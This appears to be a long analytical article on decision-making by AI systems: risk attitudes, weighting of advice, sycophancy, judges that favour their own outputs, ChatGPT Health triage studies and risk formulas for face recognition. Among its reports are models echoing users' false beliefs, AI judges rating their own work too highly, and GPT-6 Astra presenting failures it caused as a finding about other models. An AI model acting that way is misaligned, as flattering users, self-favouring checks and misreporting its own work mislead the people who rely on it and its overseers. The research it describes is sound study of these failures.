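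The ratings changed with how the outcomes were presented, which should not have mattered. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated gains more strongly than losses when they saw one outcome per prompt. When they rated all the outcomes together, GPT-5-nano rated gains and losses equally strongly, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. The ratings also did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did, so an operator can't rely on asking a model how a loss would feel to predict how it will gamble.

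### Whose attitude to risk?

Both questions in the 1979 pair open with the words "In addition to whatever you own", but a language model owns nothing. A person's wealth affects whether they should accept a gamble. Under the common assumption that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, someone with $1,000 should refuse an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500, because taking it is worth the same to them as having about $894 for certain. Someone with $100,000 should accept the same gamble.

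One answer is that the model only imitates people. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that human language contains judgements about risk, and that models acquired the bias when they learned the language. In its experiments, a model's attitude to risk depended on how the prompt described the scenario. We would expect this from imitation, but people's attitudes to risk also vary between settings, so the result doesn't rule out that the model has a preference.

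On economists' revealed-preference view, a utility function is a summary of choices. Anything that chooses consistently has one, whatever goes on inside it and even if it has no wealth or feelings. The portfolio choices come close to meeting this standard, but the models that reversed their choice in the 1979 pair do not meet it, because no single attitude to risk explains what they chose.

It is also unclear which of a model's choices should have to be consistent with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. A language model can play a cautious pensioner in one conversation and a trader in the next. Andrews suggests fixing a role and testing for consistency within it, but also warns that a model could pass every test and still have terrible goals.

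Decisions about investments should reflect the risk attitude of the person whose money is at risk. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, all of which were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Their formula scores a portfolio with expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, both in per cent, as *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where a higher *β* means more dislike of risk. The estimated *β* was 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% and a safer one with 6% and 10%, Qwen3-8B would favour the riskier portfolio (6.9 against 5.6) and Ministral 3 8B the safer one (4.4 against −1.4).

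A customer who says only "choose the portfolio you prefer" would therefore get a different investment if the model changed, even though neither model had made a mistake. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of *β*, one close to indifference to risk and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both. A developer can set a model's attitude to risk, but someone still has to find out the customer's attitude.

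## Experiments on whom and what machines trust

Advice is evidence, so a rational decision-maker weights it by how reliable and independent the adviser is. Suppose a system answers 80% of yes–no questions correctly, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with one of its answers. The odds that the answer is right start at 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the disagreement multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, the chance that the adviser rejects a right answer divided by the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The new odds are 12 to 7, a probability of 63%, so switching would be an error. If the adviser had agreed, the probability would have risen to 90%.

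With a single independent adviser, the system should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than it is. If two independent advisers at 70% both disagree with the system, the probability that its answer is right falls to 42%, so it should switch. Two advisers who repeat the same witness count as one, like the copied fraud alerts.

The adviser should also be independent of the system. Suppose they share some of their mistakes, so that both are wrong on 15% of questions instead of the 6% expected by chance. They then disagree on 20% of questions. The system's answer has a 75% chance of being right when they disagree and an 81% chance when they agree, so asking a very similar adviser should change confidence in that answer only slightly.

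### Clinging to an answer and giving in to contradiction

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London compared a model's use of advice with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then described a fictitious adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser gave the same answer, the opposite answer or no answer.

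In half the trials the second prompt showed Gemma its own first answer, and in the other half it replaced the answer with "xx". Hiding the answer this way is impossible with people, who remember what they said. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions. The researchers measured its confidence in its first answer from token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling, and compared its final confidence with the confidence given by Bayes' rule.

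| Adviser's answer | Gemma changed its answer: first answer hidden | First answer shown | Confidence minus Bayes' rule: hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Same | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma had no new information, so keeping its first answer was reasonable. But seeing that answer again left its confidence 0.21 too high, as if the answer were evidence of its own correctness.

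Contradiction had the opposite effect. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, and supporting advice 1.10 times as far. The comparison with Bayes' rule is needed because even a rational system's confidence falls further after disagreement (from 80% to 63%) than it rises after agreement (from 80% to 90%). With the first answer visible, the two errors largely cancelled out.

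An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question does no better than chance, yet Gemma switched to its answer more than half the time when its own initial confidence was below 77%. For advisers with accuracies of 60% and 70%, this threshold rose to 92% and 96%, when it should have been 60% and 70%. At 80% confidence, Gemma would therefore usually have switched to a 70% adviser's answer, which is the error in the opening example. The prompt also described the adviser as having learned from the same dataset, which suggests that the two share mistakes. When Gemma is the more reliable of the two, shared mistakes make disagreement an even weaker reason to switch. The correct thresholds given here assume an independent adviser, so they may understate the overreaction.

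In a task that Gemma could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, the researchers planted a wrong answer as if it were Gemma's own. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real one, so it wasn't simply copying the visible answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, also kept their answers more often when they could see them, and GPT-4o overreacted to contradiction as well. DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all.

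People tend to revise their judgements only partly after receiving advice. Psychologists call this pattern egocentric discounting, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) summarises it. Partial revision is often correct, as the opening example shows. Like people, Gemma revised too little when it could see its first answer, but it revised too much when it could not. An operator can therefore change how much weight the model gives advice by leaving its earlier answer in the conversation or deleting it.

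### How reliable must an adviser be?

If a source's stated reliability is low enough, a model should move away from its advice. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, and any option picked by a source that is right 0% of the time must be wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, along with an answer chosen by a predictor whose reliability was stated. Both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's answer when the stated reliability was 25%, and even when it was 0%. A stated reliability of 1% moved them further than one of 5%. Naming an option may be enough to draw a model towards it, much as seeing a random number can shift an estimate.

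How reliable an adviser must be to help also depends on who receives the advice. In tests of nine models, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the minimum reliability rose with a model's own competence on the question. On questions that a model would solve alone about one time in ten, a source that made only near-miss errors improved eight of the nine models even if it was always wrong, presumably because a near miss gave them something to work from. Five models also had a range of competence in which this kind of source lowered their accuracy however reliable it was. A rational receiver would have avoided that loss by ignoring the advice.

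A rule such as "defer to any source above 80%" therefore can't be best for every question, because it would help a system that is right 60% of the time and harm one that is right 95% of the time.

Advice can even override evidence a model can see. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models had to navigate to a target on a map. Command A and GPT-4.1-mini reached more targets when they had the full map, but adding misleading directions to the same map made them fail more often. The false directions did harm when they began with different steps from the right route, but helped when they began with the same steps, perhaps because they got the model moving the right way. These two groups of routes came from different maps, which could also explain the difference. Results for a third model, from the Gemini family, are hard to interpret because most of its full-map runs ended before it made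 a usable move.

### Sycophancy

Factual sycophancy occurs when a model endorses a user's false belief that it would otherwise reject. The usual explanation is that training on people's ratings taught models to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue instead that models revise their answers in light of new information, which is generally useful, but give too much weight to information from the user.

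Researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on academic questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added one sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an expert or a textbook than when the user simply believed it. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often than the user's.

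These comparisons are consistent with the models updating on evidence. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when the user attributed it to a friend, which shows misplaced trust more directly.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. A separate task tested whether the models could use this information by making the best choice depend on whether the user would see the response. The result is evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to please whoever was watching. It is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because a habit learned from people's ratings could persist when nobody is watching.

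If sycophancy is part of how models ordinarily update their answers, a less sycophantic model may just be less likely to change its answer, whatever the source of the suggestion. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. The suggested answer was right in half of these cases.

| Model (2026) | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the trustworthy source's answer |
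|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was much harder to mislead and to correct. Prompts that warned models against sycophancy lowered the rates at which they were misled and corrected. In two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. About a third of the 1,000 weights were selected again when the researchers used only claims from reliable sources.

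A fair measure of sycophancy therefore has to subtract the part of a model's shift that the evidence warrants. *BASIL* (2025) does this without an answer key by comparing the shift with Bayesian updating. The comparison still needs a figure for the user's reliability, which nobody has in ordinary conversation.

Sycophancy also makes a model useless as an independent adviser. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim and believes a chatbot is an independent judge with 70% reliability. Given that belief, the chatbot's agreement should make them 90% sure. But if the chatbot always agrees, whether they are right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and they should stay at 80%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that mistaking a sycophantic chatbot for an independent judge can mislead even a perfectly Bayesian user with no confirmation bias. It would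 also mislead a software agent that asks a sycophantic agent to check its work.

### Biased remarks in the conversation

Users pass on ways of reasoning to models as well as claims. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a biased message from a user makes the model's next decision more biased. They tested eight models from 2024 on management scenarios for nine biases, taken from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Each model made the decision with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed one of the nine biases. A set of 24,300 machine-written messages covered every pairing of a user's bias with a bias in the model.

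The table gives the average size of the bias for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Any message raised Llama 3.1 8B's bias score, but a biased one raised it less than a neutral one. Without the neutral message for comparison, it would have looked as if biased users made the model more biased. The neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models. Compared with the neutral message, the biased content significantly lowered the score in five models and raised it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

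Users didn't pass on their particular biases to the models either. An anchored message, for example, had no special effect on anchoring. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the only bias that rose in all eight models, and it rose whatever bias the user expressed.

The scores ignore the direction of each shift, so noise can look like bias, as it can in the original benchmark. A message before the decision may have made the answers more erratic rather than more biased. An operator whose model will work in long conversations should measure its biases in conversations, because an isolated prompt can give a different figure.

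### Trust in people and news outlets

Psychologists often divide a person's trustworthiness into competence, benevolence and integrity. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) described people who were high or low on each trait and asked models and human participants to make decisions about them in five scenarios, such as how much to lend them or how many hours to let them babysit. Both models and participants distinguished high from low descriptions, and in most scenarios they gave larger loans or more hours to people described as having more competence and integrity.

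The models usually gave benevolence more weight than people did. People's ratings of the three traits were highly correlated, which suggests a halo effect, where someone who seems competent also seems kinder and more honest. Some models showed a similar effect, while others treated the traits as almost separate. If the traits don't actually go together, the halo effect means counting one piece of evidence three times. In that case, a model without it would be less like people but closer to the rational standard.

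Trust games measure trust with money instead of ratings. In the standard version, one player receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. In 2024 Xie, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4 behaved much as people do in the first player's role.

Sending money is profitable on average if the first player can expect to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. A player who expects 40% back would expect to gain 20 cents on every dollar sent, and would send all $10 if they cared only about expected winnings. A player who sends $5 may have less trust, dislike risk or think that half is a polite amount. The game can't separate these motives even in people, who can spend their winnings, unlike a model.

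*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared how three models from 2024 rated news outlets with expert ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two services that assess news sites. GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the outlets with medium credibility as unreliable and Llama 3.1 labelled 66%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more balanced. Some of this gap may reflect each model's threshold for labelling an outlet unreliable. The models also rated outlets too high or too low depending on the outlets' political orientation, which thresholds explain less convincingly.

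*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes two examples that suggest how such errors arise. A Llama model gave the *Witney Gazette* a medium rating after guessing from the web address what the site covered, although the experts rated it high. The model gave another site a low rating because it could find no information about the site. The experts agreed with that rating, but the reasoning was poor. A lack of information calls for uncertainty rather than disbelief, and the same reasoning would give a low rating to an honest site that had just opened.

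A rating also doesn't show which source a model will follow when two disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests this by giving models two conflicting facts, each attributed to a different kind of source, such as a newspaper, a government or a social media account. The facts are equally plausible, so a consistent preference must come from the source.

### From a trust score to a decision

To compare an integrity score of six out of seven with a verification threshold of 0.95, an operator first has to convert the score to a probability by finding out how often parties with that score perform as needed. If they do so 90% of the time, the score means a trust of 0.90, which is below the threshold, so the operator should still check them. This calibration is impossible in the experiments on loans and babysitters because the people described are fictional, so their performance can't be observed.

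Experimenters also write descriptions that are true by definition, whereas loan applicants usually describe themselves. Suppose 95% of reliable borrowers and 90% of unreliable ones call themselves dependable. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and should hardly affect the loan decision. A model that reacts strongly to the word "dependable" would match people's judgments in the experiment, but applicants could easily cheat it in practice.

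Rates of following advice need similarly careful interpretation, because experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong. In the main tests by Shapira and colleagues, the advice was always wrong, so following it could only lower accuracy. Outside the laboratory, a textbook that contradicts a model is often right.

Suppose that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 keep the same adoption rates on yes–no questions, that trustworthy sources are right in 90% of their disagreements with the model, and that users are right in 10%. After a disagreement with a trustworthy source, Sonnet 5 would be right 88% of the time and Opus 5 only 32%. After a disagreement with a user, Sonnet 5 would be right 28% of the time and Opus 5 73%. Sonnet 5 would do better overall if more than about 45% of the disagreements came from trustworthy sources; otherwise Opus 5 would. Developers could therefore reasonably use the same test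 results to choose different models for a hospital system that mostly reads reference works and a chatbot that mostly receives opinions.

### Judges of their own work

Companies often use a language model to judge the output of language models, sometimes including its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better. If outside judges pick that model's answers in 60% of the same comparisons, only the remaining 10 percentage points suggest self-preference.

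*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the ranks that models gave their own answers to medical questions with the ranks that a panel of other models gave the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the panel did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Removing the detailed scoring guide didn't weaken the effect.

Hiding the authors' names barely helped, and revealing them even reduced self-preference by about 8%. The judges therefore seem to favour something in the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges prefer text they find more predictable and the output of models that behave like them. If so, a panel that includes models closely related to the judge will share some of its preference, and the comparison will understate the bias.

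Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Greater capability did not reduce self-preference in these models and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in every model, relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and low in GPT-4o.

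AI judges don't favor answers from their own model family in every task. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used three leading models as judges and found no strong tendency for them to pass their own family's answers more often. The judges decided whether each response was acceptable, which may leave less room for preference than ranking several good answers. The main problem was Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it graded alone, its results varied more than the other judges' and agreed least with human ratings.

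A model that favours its own work is bad at checking it. With the checkpoint's costs of 1 for a check and 20 for an error, a self-review that catches only a fifth of the errors lowers the verification threshold from 0.95 to 0.75. At a trust of 0.90, only an independent check would be worthwhile.

The research group Epoch AI tests leading models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do, a mistake that a self-review could easily miss.

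## Tests of applied systems and records of their use

Tests of a finished product measure the answers its users would receive, and records of its use show what happened when people acted on those answers. Both are closer to real decisions than a question about a slot machine, but the causes of a bad outcome are harder to identify. It can come from the model's estimate, the cut-off that turns the estimate into an action, or the way people read the result.

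### A friend's opinion of the symptoms

OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for the public's medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested its advice on how urgently to seek care (triage).

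In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 30 medical scenarios, which they wrote in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. For each of the 60 versions, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home and watching the symptoms, B for a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks, C for seeing a doctor within a day or two, or D for going straight to an emergency department.

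The researchers ran every vignette in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants combined the patient's sex, the patient's race, an obstacle to care such as lack of insurance, and, to test for anchoring, a sentence quoting someone else's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". They ran each prompt once, in a new conversation, between 9 and 11 January. The product used gpt-5-mini.

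Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. Half the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level, and the rest were borderline cases where two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

In borderline cases, 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) differed from the baseline answer without a quoted opinion, compared with 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Shifts were therefore four times as common with a quoted opinion, and the overall odds of a shift were (32/208)/(8/232), or 4.5, times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Their ratio is larger because their statistical model compares responses to the same vignette, and answers to some vignettes shift much more easily than others.

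Each prompt was run only once, so the study did not measure random variation directly. The 8 shifts without a quoted opinion give a rough estimate of it, because those prompts still varied in race, sex and obstacles to care, none of which had a significant effect. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 32 shifts with a quoted opinion. The study was too small to rule out an effect of race, since its data were consistent with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for black patients to 14 points more.

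The direction of the shifts is less clear than their number. The paper's abstract describes friends and relatives who played down the symptoms, but its methods section adds that some of the quoted opinions were false alarms. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Eight of the 40 occurred without a quoted opinion, so between 13 and 21 of the other 32 were towards less urgent care. Because the quoted opinions included both reassurance and alarm, this count can't show whether the answers moved towards the anchor. The researchers have released the prompts and responses, so anyone could check by matching each shift to the opinion quoted in its prompt.

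In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 20 of 112 responses without a quoted opinion and 15 of 112 with one. The difference was not significant. In their published reply to reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that context can change the answer in borderline cases but has less influence when clinical signs are strong. This explanation fits Owusu and Feldman's finding that anchors shift a model's answers less when it is confident.

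However, the two comparisons used different measures. The one for borderline cases counted changes in either direction, while the one for clear cases counted only advice that was not urgent enough. If reassurance caused some of these errors in clear cases and false alarms prevented others, the two effects would cancel out.

### Two conditions behind the headline

News reports focused on another result, that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. This was 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 were about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

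| Condition | Version | Responses below "emergency" |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With findings | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With findings | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, aortic dissection | Both | 0 of 128 |

The researchers added the last four conditions on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. Pooling all six gives 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that variants that hardly change the output are not separate tests. On that view, the study tested six emergencies, and the product nearly always failed on one, sometimes failed on another and never failed on the other four.

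Quoted opinions can't explain most of the missed emergencies. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, 35 responses in these clear cases were not urgent enough, and 15 of those involved a quoted opinion. Two of the 35 were responses to non-emergencies, so at least 18 of the 33 missed emergencies involved no quoted opinion.

The explanations that came with the answers suggest that the cut-off was too high. In the asthma case, one mentioned slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but others described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. If waiting during a real emergency is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the patient should go whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The probability could easily be higher than that for an attack that "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening".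 When both C and D were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose C 72.7% of the time, which also fits a cut-off that is too high. The evidence is indirect, though, because a written explanation may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

Stated confidence did not help find the errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and this small difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found the same problem in other products. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

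As a separate safeguard, ChatGPT Health could display a banner linking to a crisis line when a patient described thoughts of suicide, but its appearance was affected by test results that should not have mattered. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when only symptoms were given, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal blood test results. In another scenario, it appeared more often with the results than without them, so users could not learn a simple rule for when to expect it.

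### OpenAI's reply and the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* (2026), the company welcomed such research but said that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context. The study's prompt did rule out such an exchange, since it required ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients would do no better, because their messages are less complete than a doctor's vignette.

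Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the effect of answer format. They used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each model 25 times requiring a letter answer and 25 times allowing a free-text answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its letter answers and all of its free-text answers. GPT-5.2 recommended it in 4 letter answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and both recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

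This seemed to support OpenAI, but a second experiment partly reversed the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the quoted opinions or obstacles to care. They also rewrote each vignette in the style of a patient's message, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency had not changed.

| Prompt | Answer | Acceptable, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
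|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text now looked worse, and with patients' messages it produced almost the original headline figure. This is partly due to the scoring. Two language models had to convert each free-text answer into a letter, and every answer they rated too low was a C. In a typical one, the patient with diabetes was told to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. No single letter fits a conditional plan like this, and the researchers found such conditions in 60% of the free-text answers.

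The answers treated as correct are also disputable. The physician who checked the scoring did not agree that the asthma patient necessarily needed the emergency department, and that case accounts for 28 of the 33 original errors. If the physician is right, most of those errors reflect a disagreement between doctors.

The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so none of this clears it. In the original data, it rated the urgency of one of the four emergency vignettes too low in the basic variant, but four answers are too few to compare with the other models' rates. The format also can't explain all differences between models. The benchmarking study *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems and found advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5,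 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1.

### What survives for anchoring

The objection about format weakens the anchoring result less, because the prompts with and without a quoted opinion used the same format. Requiring a letter as the answer can still distort the size of the effect, because a slight change near the border between C and D counts as a whole level, while a larger change that doesn't cross a border isn't recorded.

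The evidence supports only the modest claim that, in January 2026, someone else's opinion made ChatGPT Health's choice between two acceptable levels of urgency less stable. Thirty of the 32 shifts stayed within the acceptable range, and the study did not link the opinions to missed emergencies. Whether this is anchoring in the strict sense is debatable, because a friend who has seen the patient knows something about the illness, which makes the remark weak advice rather than an irrelevant number.

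Other models may respond differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the original symptoms-only prompts for asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, both clear cases in which the original study had found no significant effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, and its answers varied most when the prompt included a quoted opinion.

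Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, studied a different kind of anchor, the patient's opening complaint. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read conversations between a nurse and a patient and assigned a level of urgency at five points in each. The first was after four turns, by which time the patient had stated the main complaint. Another language model wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and two clinicians wrote 50 more.

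The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with larger penalties for larger errors. Given a complete written record, the models scored from 0.59 to 0.70. They did worse with conversations, and their scores did not improve significantly after the first four turns. The conversations did contain the necessary information, since three clinicians who read 50 of them and decided for themselves when to commit to a level scored from 0.89 to 0.94. The best model under the same conditions, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.30.

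Deleting the opening complaint changed the models' scores at every later point, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. The models therefore relied heavily on the complaint, but the label "anchoring" fits only partly. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, scores returned to normal once the models had read it, so its content seems to matter more than its position. The four open models also gave the correct level a lower probability as the conversation went on. If anchoring means adjusting too little from a starting point, it would leave estimates short of the truth, but these estimates moved away from it.

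### Adding up the risk of a face

A product can also mislead its operators through the formula that summarises its errors. Lai, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Risks of Biases in Cognitive Decision Support Systems*, tried to express a face matcher's uneven accuracy as one risk figure for each traveller. They trained a neural network on the photographs of 1,199 people described earlier and measured two errors. A false match accepts someone as another person, and a missed match fails to recognise someone. Their formula is

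risk = cost of a false match × false-match rate + cost of a missed match × missed-match rate.

For a checkpoint, the paper sets the cost of a false match at 10 and the cost of a missed match at 1, the same ratio as in the first section. Its table gives a false-match rate of 0.0012 and a missed-match rate of 0.0208 for people born in the 1930s, so the risk is 10 × 0.0012 + 1 × 0.0208 = 0.0328. The paper instead gives 10 × 0.0208 + 1 × 0.0012 = 0.2092, which is more than six times the correct value because each cost is applied to the wrong rate.

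*Risk, Trust, and Bias*, by the same team, attributes about 95% of the risk in its checkpoint example to false matches, but the same swap of error rates affects this result. With the rates as labelled in the table and one traveller in ten an impostor, the risk is 10 × 0.0012 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0208 × 0.9, or about 0.020, and false matches make up only 6% of it. An operator who trusted the 95% figure would make the matcher stricter, which would increase the missed matches that cause most of the risk.

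The table's overall false-match rate, 0.0001, also seems implausibly low for an average of the rates by decade of birth, which are all at least 0.0003 except for a rate of zero for the 1920s. The likely reason is that the network had to pick one identity from a list, and the rate divides its errors by the number of wrong identities available. A small group has fewer wrong identities, so the same number of errors gives a higher rate. The rate of 0.0105 for people born in the 1980s may therefore reflect how few of them there were more than the danger of admitting an impostor.

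Lai and colleagues calculate a traveller's total risk by adding the risks for six attributes: decade of birth, sex, ethnicity, glasses, beard and moustache. One example traveller is an Asian man born in the 1930s with no glasses, beard or moustache. The example assigns a loss of 1 to both errors, as the paper does in its later examples.

| Attribute | Risk |
|---|---|
| Born in the 1930s | 0.0220 |
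| Male | 0.0750 |
| Asian | 0.0667 |
| No glasses | 0.0924 |
| No beard | 0.0977 |
| No moustache | 0.0948 |
| Sum | 0.4486 |

The sum for this man is almost five times the whole population's risk of 0.0942, even though his age, sex and ethnicity all have below-average risks. If the matcher fails to recognise him once, the error raises the rates for men, Asian people, people without beards and the other three groups, so adding the six rates counts it six times. Including eye colour as a seventh attribute would raise his calculated risk again, even if the matcher made no more mistakes.

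The correct figure is the error rate among people who share all six attributes. The network that Lai and colleagues drew includes a table for the probability of a correct match for each combination of attributes, which would give this rate. But their categories allow 784 combinations, so with 1,199 people, most combinations contain few people or none. A rougher method multiplies the average error rate, 0.0942, by each attribute's risk relative to that average, which gives about 0.013. This method assumes that the attributes act separately, which nobody has tested here, but adding an attribute with average risk does leave the answer unchanged.

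### Thirteen false alarms in four million faces

Records of live face recognition can be used to calculate what share of a deployed system's alerts are true. London's Metropolitan Police park vans with cameras in busy streets, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist, usually of 17,000 to 19,000 people. The software alerts officers when the similarity score is at least 0.64. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the results for each location. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against such surveillance, reports the results of a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

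| | Metropolitan Police, 6 January to 7 September 2026 | British Transport Police trial, reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 4.07 million | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,435 | 1 |
| False alerts | 13 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | about 3 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 99.5% | 0% |

The Metropolitan Police figure includes about 40 alerts that officers did not classify as true or false. Even if all of them were false, nearly 98% of alerts would be true.

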